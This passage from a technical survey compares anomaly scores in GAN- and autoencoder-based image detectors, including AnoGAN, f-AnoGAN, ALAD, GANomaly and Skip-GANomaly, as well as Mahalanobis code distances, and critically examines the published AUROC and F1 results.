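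The variant used the same trained GAN as AnoGAN but replaced the feature distance, in both the search and the score, with a term from earlier work on filling in missing parts of images. That term is small when the discriminator rates the generated patch as real. It should contribute little, because it never compares the patch with the input and a good generator makes realistic patches for healthy and diseased inputs alike. Yet using the feature distance instead raised the AUROC by only 0.01. The feature distance beat the output-based term when each was used alone to score patches, but the advantage almost disappeared when each was added to the residual. Schlegl and colleagues attribute this to the good performance of the residual. They conclude that the residual loss alone works well for finding the code and that their additions bring a slight improvement.

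Changing the model had a much larger effect. The adversarial autoencoder used the same score formula as AnoGAN but replaced the generator with an encoder and decoder, and it reached only 0.73. According to Schlegl and colleagues, it adapted too closely to anomalous images. This is a familiar failure in which the model reconstructs the anomaly too, and the discriminator features did not make up for it.

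The difference of 0.01 is too small to show whether the features help. The team gives no margin of error, and the thousands of test patches come from only 20 cases, so many of them are similar. The labels also cover only fluid, but AnoGAN flagged other lesions too, including small bright spots called hyperreflective foci. These detections count as false alarms when the patch contains no fluid.

AnoGAN locates the anomaly within a patch using only the absolute pixel differences. The feature distance affects only the score of the whole patch.

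### A trained encoder instead of the search

AnoGAN is slow because it takes five hundred gradient steps per image, so *f-AnoGAN* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2019) replaces the search with an encoder. It first trains a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives an unbounded score instead of a probability. It then trains the encoder $E$ to work with the finished generator and discriminator.

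The blogger iamseungjun (2020), in *[Paper Review] f-AnoGAN* summarises three ways of training the encoder that the f-AnoGAN team examined. The first generates an image from a random code, encodes that image and minimises the distance between the two codes. This encoder is not trained on real images, so it reconstructs even normal scans with limited accuracy. The second encodes a real image and minimises the pixel error of its reconstruction, like an ordinary autoencoder, but the reconstructions do not always look like realistic normal images. The team adopted the third, called izi_f, which minimises both the pixel error and the distance between the discriminator features of the image and its reconstruction.

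The resulting anomaly score, as *Anomaly Detection and Automatic Labeling for Solar Cell Quality Inspection* sets it out, is

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\|x - G(E(x))\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\|f(x) - f(G(E(x)))\|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $n_d$ the number of features and $\kappa$ the weight of the feature term. Dividing by $n$ and $n_d$ turns both sums into averages, so a layer with more features does not automatically count for more. Later users have often kept the formula as it is. *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy* applies it to tissue images with both averages weighted equally and takes the features from the layer before the discriminator's last. For locating defects, the solar-cell study uses pixel differences alone, as AnoGAN does.

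The encoder's last layer addresses the problem of point A by limiting every number in the code to between −1 and 1, or one standard deviation either side of the centre. In the line example, A would get a code of 1 instead of 8, its copy would be (1, 0), and its error would rise from 0 to 7. However, an ordinary point at (2, 0) would get an error of 1, twice that of the anomaly B. This drawback was evidently smaller in f-AnoGAN, where iamseungjun reports that the limit improved accuracy for every encoder design the team examined.

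*Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* (Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg, 2019) tested the parts of the f-AnoGAN score on two other kinds of image. In one test, cars from CIFAR-10 were normal and the other nine classes anomalous. In the other, living cells under a microscope were normal, and debris such as bubbles was anomalous. The table gives AUROCs for models trained without anomalies.

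| Score from f-AnoGAN | Cars | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error and discriminator term | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pixel error alone | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Pixel error after contrast normalisation | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The full score's AUROC is 0.04 and 0.05 higher than that of the pixel error, but this gain is not evidence that the discriminator term carries useful information. Both scores are worse than chance, and adding pure noise to such a score also raises its AUROC towards 0.5.

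Contrast normalisation made a far larger difference. It rescales each image and its reconstruction separately so that the darkest pixel becomes 0 and the brightest 1. Without it, low-contrast images have small errors because their pixel values lie close together, which is the same bias towards simple inputs. As in Zhou's experiments with classifier features, correcting for the size of the input helped more than adding a new term to the score.

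Berg and colleagues' own model, which trains its encoder together with the GAN, gives a slightly fairer test of the discriminator term because its pixel error was not below chance on cells. Adding the term raised the AUROC on cells from 0.51 to 0.55. With 256 test images of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the gain is small and uncertain. Normalising the contrast instead gave 0.78. The team left the discriminator term out of its final score because it had not improved detection, and used a latent term instead.

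The comparison has two weaknesses. With only 5,000 training images of cars, f-AnoGAN never learned to generate convincing ones, so the result for cars mainly reflects a poor generator. Berg and colleagues also describe the discriminator term as a difference between discriminator outputs, whereas the published formula uses a distance between features. They say, however, that they ran the default implementation.

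### Four scores from the same model

Zenati and colleagues isolated the effect of the score by computing four different scores from the same kind of trained model. Their detector, ALAD, has a special discriminator that takes two images at once. During training, a real pair consists of an input and an exact duplicate, $(x, x)$, and a fake pair consists of an input and its reconstruction, $(x, \hat{x})$. (ALAD also has a discriminator for latent codes, which the next section covers.)

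Somepalli, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Mirrored AutoEncoders*, explain why it helps to show the discriminator an image and its reconstruction as a pair. An ordinary discriminator looks at one image at a time, so it doesn't penalize a model trained on many kinds of photograph for reconstructing a cat as a convincing airplane. A discriminator that sees both images can detect the mismatch. In one of their examples, a model with an ordinary discriminator reconstructed the house number 30 as a 9, while the version with pairs produced a 30.

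ALAD's anomaly score is the feature distance between the two kinds of pair:

$$A(x) = \|f(x, x) - f(x, \hat{x})\|_1$$

The optimal-discriminator argument also applies when the discriminator takes pairs. If the model rebuilds normal data perfectly, the real and fake pairs are identical, and an optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for both. Zenati and colleagues give this as their reason for using the discriminator's features instead of its output.

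They compared this score with the discriminator output and with the $L_1$ and $L_2$ reconstruction errors. Two of the datasets were tabular. KDD99 describes network connections, and Arrhythmia contains 452 heart records with 274 measurements each. They flagged 20% of inputs in KDD99 and 15% in Arrhythmia, to match the share of anomalies in each. For these two datasets they reported F1, which combines precision with the share of anomalies found and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Random flagging would give an F1 of about 0.20 on KDD99 and 0.15 on Arrhythmia. On the image datasets, they treated one class at a time as normal.

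| Score | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) | SVHN (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ reconstruction error | 0.919 | 0.473 | 0.578 | 0.607 |
| $L_2$ reconstruction error | 0.939 | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.601 |
| Discriminator output | 0.929 | 0.382 | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| Discriminator features | 0.950 | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.607 |

Discriminator features outperformed the discriminator output on all four datasets. On images, the output scored 0.504 and 0.540, little better than chance. The printed formula for this score appears to have the wrong sign, because it is the logarithm of the output, which is higher for pairs that look real. Reversing the sign would not help, since it would lower the image results to 0.496 and 0.460. On KDD99, however, the output slightly outperformed the $L_1$ error, which also suggests that it can work on some data.

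Whether discriminator features outperform reconstruction error depends on the dataset. On Arrhythmia, features raised F1 by more than 0.04 over either reconstruction error. On KDD99 the gain was smaller, but the results were far more stable, varying by about 0.002 between runs, compared with 0.063 for the $L_1$ error. On images, features gave no gain. They tied with $L_1$ on CIFAR-10 and scored 0.007 below $L_2$ on SVHN, which is well within the reported variation of 0.02 to 0.03.

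The picket-fence argument predicts the opposite, since pixel distance should be least reliable on images. ALAD's reconstructions may explain the result, because both kinds of distance are small when the copy of an anomaly is close to the original. When threes were the normal class in SVHN, ALAD also rebuilt other digits fairly well, although the copies tended to look like threes. When cars were the normal class in CIFAR-10, it did the same with trucks and ships. Somepalli and colleagues later measured ALAD's AUROC at 0.397 with cars as the normal class, so it tended to rank the other classes as more normal than cars.

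Even with better features, ALAD scored lower on the Arrhythmia dataset than an isolation forest, a much older method that separates unusual points with random decision trees. The isolation forest reached an F1 of 0.530. Zenati and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 452 records may be too few for a deep network.

ALAD uses features instead of reconstruction error, so this comparison does not show whether adding the two would beat either one alone. *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection*, published in 2026, tests such sums on slices of lung scans. It is only a rough parallel because it uses a transformer on image tokens instead of a GAN discriminator. Reconstruction error alone reached an AUROC of 0.825, the transformer alone 0.848, and both together 0.880. A third term, based on the distance between an image's codes and a learned codebook, scored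 0.853 alone. Adding reconstruction error to it lowered the result to 0.836, yet the sum of all three reached 0.922. A term that harms one combination can evidently improve another, so testing terms only alone or in pairs may give the wrong answer about the full sum.

### When anomalies have the smaller feature distance

All these scores assume that anomalies have larger feature distances than normal inputs. Somepalli and colleagues found that this assumption fails when CIFAR-10 photographs are the normal data and SVHN house numbers are the anomalies. Their adversarial mirrored autoencoder has a discriminator for pairs, like ALAD's, and they first scored inputs by the same feature distance, which they call the R-score. Its AUROC was 0.442, and they report that house numbers tended to get lower R-scores than the photographs. They also report that ALAD and many other autoencoder-based detectors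 behave the same way.

This problem resembles the one pixel error has with simple inputs, and moving from pixels to discriminator features had not removed the bias. House numbers are less varied than the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Somepalli and colleagues found that their correction helped most when the normal data were more diverse than the anomalies.

Their correction treats a distance as suspicious if it is unusually small as well as if it is unusually large. They compute the R-score of every training image, fit a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the results, and measure how probable a new image's R-score is under that curve. A low probability marks an anomaly. Ranking images this way is the same as ranking them by

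$$\frac{|R(x) - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 10 and $\sigma$ is 2. If a higher R-score means more anomalous, a house number with an R-score of 4 looks more normal than a photograph with an R-score of 11. After the correction, the house number scores 3 and the photograph 0.5.

The table shows the AUROC before and after the correction, with everything else in the method unchanged.

| Normal data | Anomalies | R-score | Corrected score |
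|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.442 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.890 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.501 | 0.551 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The correction barely reduces performance where the R-score already worked. It needs no anomalies and applies to any score that is a single number, so it might also help with pixel error, for example on the blurred photographs that a VAE rebuilt too well. It requires the anomalies' scores to be higher or lower than those of normal data, but the scores hardly differ on CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble those of CIFAR-10.

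The rise in AUROC from 0.442 to 0.958 is hard to reconcile with the explanation that house numbers simply score lower. After the correction, a house number whose R-score is below the mean outranks only photographs that lie closer to the mean, all of which had higher R-scores than it did. If every house number were below the mean, the corrected AUROC could therefore be no higher than the share of pairs that the R-score had ranked the wrong way round, which is 1 − 0.442 = 0.558. Unless the two figures come from differently trained models, reaching 0.958 requires at least 40% of the house numbers to score above the mean. The house numbers would then lie on both sides of the photographs, and reversing the R-score would have raised its AUROC only to 0.558.

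In other tests, training with pairs mattered at least as much as the correction. When Somepalli and colleagues replaced the paired discriminator with an ordinary one but kept the corrected score, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.503 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, and from 0.987 to 0.653 for Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) against handwritten digits. A feature distance depends on the quality of the copy, and an ordinary discriminator doesn't require the copy to match the input.

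These results also depended on some knowledge of the anomalies. Somepalli and colleagues used about 50 anomalies to choose the best model. They also used known anomalies to decide where in latent space to draw artificial negative examples for training. The best location was closer to the origin than the codes of normal data for CIFAR-10, and farther out for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. Someone with only normal data could still apply the bell-curve correction, but would have to guess where to draw the negative examples.

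## Comparing the code of an input with the code of its reconstruction

Pixel error and feature distance both compare an input directly with its reconstruction. If the model has an encoder, one can also encode the reconstruction and measure how far its code is from the input's code. This re-encoding distance is the entire anomaly score in GANomaly, a detector from 2018.

### How GANomaly works

Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, wanted to find weapons in X-ray images of luggage after training only on harmless luggage. Their model passes an image $x$ through three networks in turn. An encoder $E_1$ compresses the image into a code $z$, a decoder $G$ turns the code into a copy $\hat{x}$, and a second encoder $E_2$ compresses the copy into a code $\hat{z}$:

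$$z = E_1(x) \qquad \hat{x} = G(z) \qquad \hat{z} = E_2(\hat{x})$$

The two encoders have the same layers, but each has its own weights. Training adjusts all three networks to minimise a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{adv} + 50\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_1 + \|z - \hat{z}\|_2$$

The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ is a feature-matching loss, which makes the copies realistic. The middle term, the contextual loss, is the pixel error. The last term, the encoder loss, pulls the two codes together. After training, Akcay and colleagues score an image by the distance between the codes alone:

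$$A(x) = \|z - \hat{z}\|_1$$

The pixel error, with its weight of 50, therefore shapes the model but plays no direct part in the score.

If a bag contains a gun, Akcay and colleagues expect the first encoder to include some trace of it in the code. The decoder has learned to reconstruct only harmless luggage, so its copy shows the bag without the gun. The second encoder produces a code without that trace, so the two codes differ. Like discriminator features, codes may also be less sensitive than pixels to small errors in position when a normal image is reconstructed.

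### Anomalies that leave the codes unchanged

The copy depends on the input only through the code $z$, and $\hat{z}$ depends only on the copy. The score can therefore be written without $x$:

$$A(x) = \|z - E_2(G(z))\|_1$$

Two inputs with the same code always get the same score, however different they look. If the first encoder leaves the gun out of the code, the score cannot detect it, even if the gun is plainly missing from the copy. Point B in the line example lies well off the line but has the code 0, like the most ordinary point on the line, so the re-encoding distance cannot flag it, although pixel error does.

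With a single encoder for both codes, the distance can even be zero for every input. PCA encodes a row vector $x$ as $z = xV$ and rebuilds it as $\hat{x} = xVV^T$. Encoding the copy gives

$$\hat{z} = xVV^TV = xV = z$$

because $V^TV$ is the identity matrix. In this linear case the score is useless, so any information in it has to come from the curvature of a nonlinear network, from imperfect training, or from differences between two encoders.

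Separate encoders can help detect anomalies that are copied perfectly, because training makes the encoders agree on normal images and their copies, but not elsewhere. Point A in the line example has the code 8, far outside the normal range, and its copy is perfect, so pixel error and feature distance both miss it. If the second encoder levels off at 3, the distance between the codes is 5 and the score flags A. If the second encoder instead continues in a straight line and outputs 8, A goes undetected. ReLU networks often behave linearly far from their training data, so the disagreement is unreliable. Adding the two terms may still help, because pixel error catches B and the re-encoding distance may catch A.

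In *Progressive GANomaly*, Madzia-Madzou and Kuijf (2022) computed both codes with one encoder, which they added as an extra output of the discriminator. The distance between the codes is therefore always zero when the reconstruction is perfect. They warn that an anomaly gets an unintentionally low score if the model reconstructs it perfectly, a problem they noticed in practice. Their main change was to train the GAN on very small images first and then add layers for larger ones. For 32 by 32 pixel patches of healthy brain tissue, this raised the structural similarity between patch and reconstruction from 0.46 to 0.81, where 1 means identical.

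Detection got worse even though the copies improved. In brain scans with white matter hyperintensities, which are small bright lesions, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.61 for these patches and from 0.89 to 0.78 for patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Better copies of the lesions may partly explain this, but Madzia-Madzou and Kuijf also point to the training set, which came from only 90 people and probably included unlabelled abnormalities. The comparison was also uneven. They standardised the ordinary GANomaly scores by the median and typical deviation over the training images, but could not do this for the new version because both values had dropped to zero.

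A zero median and a zero deviation mean that the two codes had become practically identical for most training images. The encoder loss is lowest when the codes match, so on its own it would also allow a complete collapse, in which every image gets the same code. The pixel loss prevents complete collapse, since no decoder can rebuild different images from one code, but it does not stop the codes from shrinking. If the encoders divide every code by ten and the decoder multiplies it by ten, the reconstructions stay the same while the encoder loss falls tenfold. The latent scores would keep the same order and AUROC, but in a sum with pixel error the latent term would count for a tenth as much.

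Madzia-Madzou and Kuijf also tested artificial anomalies by inserting uniform disks 35 millimetres wide into a brain scan. With small patches, ordinary GANomaly detected the brightest disks perfectly. For disks of brightness 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, roughly the range of brain tissue, its AUROC was 0.10, 0.07 and 0.15, so it usually ranked them as more normal than the brain around them. A plausible reason is that a uniform patch is easier to encode consistently than real tissue. If so, the re-encoding distance has the same bias towards simple inputs as pixel error. The new version's AUROC was 0.99 at brightness 0.5 but only 0.12 at 0.4.

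### GANomaly on luggage and handwritten digits

Akcay and colleagues tested GANomaly on two sets of X-ray images. One has 230,275 image patches from a university collection, of which 122,803 show knives, guns or gun parts. The other, from the UK government, has 4,680 images of concealed firearms and 67,672 of harmless luggage. The table compares GANomaly's AUROCs with those of AnoGAN and EGBAD, an earlier detector from Zenati's group.

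| Anomalies | GANomaly | EGBAD | AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.598 |
| Gun parts | 0.662 | 0.591 | 0.511 |
| Knives | 0.520 | 0.587 | 0.599 |
| University collection overall | 0.643 | 0.597 | 0.569 |
| Concealed firearms | 0.882 | 0.712 | 0.703 |

In their text, Akcay and colleagues give the overall result as 0.666 instead of 0.643. The correct figure is probably 0.643, which is the plain average of the three weapon categories. Even that overstates the detector's performance, because knives make up more than half of the weapon images but count for only a third of the plain average. Weighting the categories by image count gives 0.620.

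For knives, GANomaly did little better than chance and worse than both older detectors. Akcay and colleagues attribute this to the simple shape of a knife. GANomaly did much better on concealed firearms, scoring 0.17 above EGBAD. But the three detectors differ in their networks and training as well as in their scores, and the study does not test GANomaly with its own pixel error as the score, so the gain may come from better reconstructions as much as from comparing codes.

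The best evidence for comparing codes comes from handwritten digits. Akcay and colleagues expected the model to reconstruct anomalies badly, and it did on luggage and CIFAR-10 photographs. However, a model that had never trained on the digit 2 reconstructed 2s well, and the re-encoding distance still detected them. The researchers conclude that codes can reveal an anomaly that is not apparent in the pixels. Their original explanation, that the decoder leaves the anomaly out, does not fit this case. The two encoders could instead disagree, or small flaws in the reconstructions could have a large effect on the codes.

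Without an AUROC for pixel error on the same 2s, the example does not establish that the codes did better. Akcay and colleagues also tuned the model with 2 as the anomalous digit. They tried several code sizes and loss weights and kept the values with the highest AUROC, which were a code of 100 numbers and weights of 1, 50 and 1. They report the same pattern on their other datasets, but someone with only normal data could not have chosen the values this way.

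### Skip-GANomaly's "latent" error

A year later the same team published a successor. Akçay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2019), in *Skip-GANomaly*, removed the second encoder and added skip connections between the remaining encoder and the decoder. The new score has two terms:

$$A(x) = \lambda R(x) + (1 - \lambda) L(x)$$

$R(x)$ is the pixel error. $L(x)$, called the latent representation score, is the distance between the activations of $x$ and $\hat{x}$ in the discriminator's last convolutional layer. It is therefore a discriminator-feature term, and it does not use the encoder's codes. Akçay and colleagues took the formula from AnoGAN. They do not state $\lambda$, but later users of the method give it as 0.9, which makes the score 0.9 times the pixel error plus 0.1 times the feature distance, the same weights AnoGAN used.

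An experiment that removes the "latent" error from Skip-GANomaly tests whether discriminator features help, so its result is not evidence about whether the re-encoding distance in GANomaly helps.

Skip-GANomaly did far better on luggage, with AUROCs of 0.972 for guns, 0.945 for gun parts and 0.904 for knives. The gain on concealed firearms was small, from 0.882 to 0.903. On CIFAR-10, with one class held out as the anomaly, its AUROC ranged from 0.953 for cars to 0.448 for birds.

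The model also reconstructed the weapons, which Akçay and colleagues attribute to the skip connections. They infer that the discriminator's features must be what detects the weapons. That is possible only if the reconstructions are imperfect, because a perfect reconstruction has a feature distance of zero. But imperfect reconstructions also have pixel error, which may be what detects the weapons instead. Scoring the same images with each term alone would have shown which term was responsible, but the study does not include this test. Its tuning experiments vary the weights of the training losses and the size of the code, but not the weight in the anomaly score.

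Xia, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative-Generative Representation Learning for One-Class Anomaly Detection*, do add a true re-encoding distance to the pixel error:

$$A(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_1 + 10\,\|z - \hat{z}\|_1$$

The DGAD detector reached an average AUROC of 0.801 on CIFAR-10 with one normal class and 0.80 on the factory photographs of MVTec AD. The experiments test several changes to the training, but none removes the re-encoding distance from the score or changes its weight of 10. They therefore don't test the argument for combining this distance with pixel error, which covers both A and B.

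### Varying the weight and dropping the loss

In *Omni-frequency Channel-selection Representations for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the weight in Skip-GANomaly's score. Their detector, OCR-GAN, extends Skip-GANomaly. It splits each image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, rebuilds the two with separate generators and adds the results. A further module lets the two encoders exchange information.

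OCR-GAN keeps Skip-GANomaly's score. Liang and colleagues tried different values of $\lambda$ on MVTec AD and found that 0.9 gave the highest AUROC. They present the results only as a curve, without numerical values or error bars, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Choosing $\lambda$ this way also relied on images of real defects.

Liang and colleagues give exact figures for the training losses. In the table, "features" is the loss they call latent, which again compares discriminator activations. The AUROCs are percentages on MVTec AD.

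| Losses in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.3 |
| Features | 94.5 |
| Adversarial | 90.5 |
| Pixels and adversarial | 97.1 |
| Pixels and features | 97.6 |
| Adversarial and features | 95.0 |
| All three | 98.3 |

Adding the feature loss to the other two raised the AUROC by 1.2 points. The full model's standard error over five runs was 0.2, so the gain is probably real, although the reduced versions have no error figures. The gain suggests that the feature loss helps train a better generator, but it doesn't show how much the feature distance contributes to the score, since a term can improve training and add nothing at test time.

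Changes to the generator had a much larger effect. Skip-GANomaly reached only 60.2 on MVTec AD in this study, with 29.9 on tiles and 19.9 on wood, both far below chance. Splitting the images by frequency raised the average to 74.8, and exchanging information between the encoders raised it to 96.9. The score formula was the same throughout. Training with artificial damage added another 1.4 points. A much smaller network, with 4 feature channels per generator instead of 64, did slightly better, at 98.7.

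### Latent consistency in training only

Some detectors use a latent term in training but leave it out of the anomaly score. ALAD is the clearest example, because Zenati and colleagues trained it with and without the term. ALAD has one discriminator for pairs of images and another for pairs of codes. For a random code $z$, the latent discriminator learns to tell the real pair $(z, z)$ from the fake pair $(z, E(G(z)))$, where the second code comes from generating an image from $z$ and encoding it. This trains the encoder to recover the code behind each generated image. The anomaly score uses only features from the image discriminator, so the latent discriminator can affect the score only through training.

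Zenati and colleagues ran the comparison with and without spectral normalisation, which stabilises training by limiting how much each layer can amplify its input. The figures after the ± signs are the reported spreads.

| Dataset and measure | Spectral normalisation | Without latent discriminator | With latent discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (AUROC) | No | 0.519 ± 0.037 | 0.529 ± 0.038 |
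| SVHN (AUROC) | Yes | 0.551 ± 0.036 | 0.575 ± 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | No | 0.570 ± 0.128 | 0.536 ± 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | Yes | 0.599 ± 0.131 | 0.607 ± 0.120 |
| KDD99 (F1) | No | 0.955 ± 0.007 | 0.951 ± 0.008 |
| KDD99 (F1) | Yes | 0.949 ± 0.004 | 0.950 ± 0.002 |
| Arrhythmia (F1) | No | 0.491 ± 0.040 | 0.512 ± 0.042 |
| Arrhythmia (F1) | Yes | 0.515 ± 0.021 | 0.497 ± 0.036 |

Adding the latent discriminator raised five of the eight results and lowered three. Every change is smaller than the spreads reported with the results, though the gain of 0.024 on SVHN with spectral normalisation comes close. On CIFAR-10, it raised the result by 0.008 with spectral normalisation and lowered it by 0.034 without.

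The spreads of about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 probably overstate the uncertainty, because the image results average over ten tasks, one for each normal class, and some classes are much harder than others. That variation affects both columns alike, so comparing them class by class over many runs could detect a small gain that is not visible in these averages. With three runs per task, the published results cannot rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

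Zenati and colleagues conclude that the latent discriminator improves results on Arrhythmia, but in the table, adding it to the model with spectral normalisation lowers F1 from 0.515 to 0.497. Elsewhere they report 0.515 for the full ALAD model, which includes the latent discriminator. Either they swapped the two entries in the table, and the latent discriminator raised F1 by 0.018, or the result they report for the full model came from a version without it.

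DGAD also uses a latent loss, but only in training. The loss averages each channel of the code over the image, then limits how much these averages vary across the normal images in a batch. When Xia and colleagues removed only this loss, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.801 to 0.772 for a model also trained to recognise rotated images, and from 0.763 to 0.742 for one also trained to recognise rearranged image pieces. These differences are larger than ALAD's, but the paper gives no error figures for them, and the loss doesn't match the code of an input to the code of its reconstruction.

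Industrial successors of GANomaly have kept its encoder loss but not its anomaly score. *GRD-Net* (Ferrari, Fraccaroli and Lamma, 2022) trains a generator with GANomaly's three losses on artificially damaged images. A separate network compares the input with the reconstruction and marks the defective area. On four product categories from MVTec AD, GRD-Net reached AUROCs between 98.5 and 100, while GANomaly reached between 70.0 and 78.5. The encoder loss can hardly explain the difference, because both detectors use it. DRÆM, an earlier detector with the same kind of marking network but no encoder loss, scored between 97.9 and 100 on three of the four categories.

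The loss values also suggest that GRD-Net's encoder loss had little effect late in training. At that stage, on images of pharmaceutical vials, the contextual loss was 0.0146 and the encoder loss was 0.000047. After multiplication by their weights of 50 and 1, the encoder loss was less than a ten-thousandth of the contextual loss. It may have mattered earlier in training, or its gradient may have been larger than its value suggests. Testing this would require training a model without the encoder loss.

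A related team put a version of this generator on a production line to inspect strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026, *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*). They trained it on 2.8 million image patches from good strips, again with the encoder loss weighted at 1. The anomaly score is one minus the structural similarity between a patch and its reconstruction, so the line computer doesn't need the second encoder. This helps it meet the limit of half a second per strip.

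The test set had 141 defective and 120 good strips, and the machine inspected each one ten times. A strip counted as correctly classified if at least seven of the ten inspections were right. By that rule, the system caught 96.8% of the defective strips and accepted 96.0% of the good ones. The team had set the thresholds using other defective strips. They did not train a version without the encoder loss or run a rival detector on the same strips. The result shows that a descendant of GANomaly can work on a factory line without comparing codes at test time, but not whether comparing them during training made any difference.

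## Distance from the training data in latent space

A code distance measures how unusual an input's code is by comparing it with the codes of the training data, whereas the re-encoding distance compares two codes derived from the same input. The code distance can be large even when the model reconstructs the input perfectly. Computing it requires the encoder and some summary of the training codes, but no decoder.

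### Four ways to measure a code distance

The simplest summary is the average training code. Plain Euclidean distance from that average treats every direction alike, although training codes may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by counting in standard deviations:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training codes and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the code varies and which numbers vary together. For a code of one number, the formula reduces to $|z - \mu|/\sigma$.

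Suppose a code has two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The codes (2, 2) and (2, −2) both lie at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.05 for (2, 2) but 8.94 for (2, −2), because normal inputs almost never combine a high first number with a low second one.

The Mahalanobis distance works badly when the training codes form several groups. For example, one-dimensional codes might form two tight groups around −5 and 5, with an overall mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5. A code of 0, which no normal input has, then gets a distance of 0, while an ordinary code of 5 gets a distance of 1.

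Measuring the distance to the nearest training codes avoids this error, since a code of 0 has no near neighbours. However, the detector has to store the training codes and search them for every new input. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) combines the two ideas by rescaling the data so that Euclidean distance in the new coordinates equals Mahalanobis distance in the old ones, and then searching for nearest neighbours as usual. This raised the mean AUROC on three industrial inspection datasets from 0.981 to 0.986, although the method uses the features of a pretrained network instead of an autoencoder's codes.

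A fitted density can also represent training codes that form several groups. For example, one can fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training codes and use the negative logarithm of its density at the new code as the score.

Training a VAE pushes its codes towards a standard normal distribution, the prior. If the codes match this prior, their mean is 0 and their covariance matrix is the identity, so the Mahalanobis distance is simply the length of the code. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) applies this to particle-beam profiles with a three-number code, and the distance grew as the accelerator's magnets drifted. The CMS experiment at CERN uses the squared length, which ranks inputs in the same order. According to *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024), its AXOL1TL filter sums the squares of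 the eight means that the encoder outputs for each collision. The filter runs without the decoder, which saves time in a system that must decide in about a microsecond.

### The line example

In the line example, the code is the position along the line, and the training codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the absolute value of the code.

| Point | Code | Code distance | Reconstruction error |
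|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A threshold of about 2.6, the 99th percentile for normal codes, flags A and accepts C. It also accepts B, whose distance is the lowest possible. Reconstruction error flags B but misses A.

Industrial process monitoring uses the same pair of measures under other names. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes one control chart for Hotelling's $T^2$, a squared Mahalanobis distance inside the model, and another for the squared prediction error, which measures what the model fails to reproduce. It calls the charts complementary and recommends using them together. In *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026), an alarm sounds if either measure exceeds its own limit. That rule would catch both A and B but would also cause more false alarms. If each limit alone gives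 a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs, the two together can give one on up to 2%. Most anomaly scores for images add the terms instead, so they need only one threshold.

### One handwritten digit as the normal class

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) tested such a sum on the MNIST digits in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They had noticed that an autoencoder trained only on zeros rebuilt some other digits with less error than about half of the zeros in the test set. Their explanation is that these digits, like point A, lie near a part of the model manifold that the training digits do not occupy.

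For each of the ten digits, they trained ten autoencoders on images of that digit alone, with codes ranging from 2 numbers to 798. The other nine digits served as anomalies. The score was

$$A(x) = \frac{D_M(E(x))}{s_D} + \frac{\ell(x, \hat{x})}{s_\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the reconstruction error, and $s_D$ and $s_\ell$ are the standard deviations of the two terms on normal validation images. Dividing by them keeps either term from dominating merely because its values are larger, and it requires no anomalies.

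The table gives six of the hundred results. Denouden and colleagues seem to reverse the usual definition of FPR95, judging by the precision-recall figures they print beside it. If so, the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of normal digits that it wrongly flags.

| Normal digit | Numbers in code | AUROC, error alone | AUROC, sum | FPR95, error alone | FPR95, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
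| 0 | 64 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.281 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.596 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 | 0.272 | 0.656 |
| 0 | 798 | 0.905 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.726 |

For the digit 2, the FPR95 was 1.000, so at least 5% of anomalies had a smaller reconstruction error than practically every normal 2. These were probably 1s, which are easy to reconstruct and make up about an eighth of the other digits. The code distance detected most of these anomalies.

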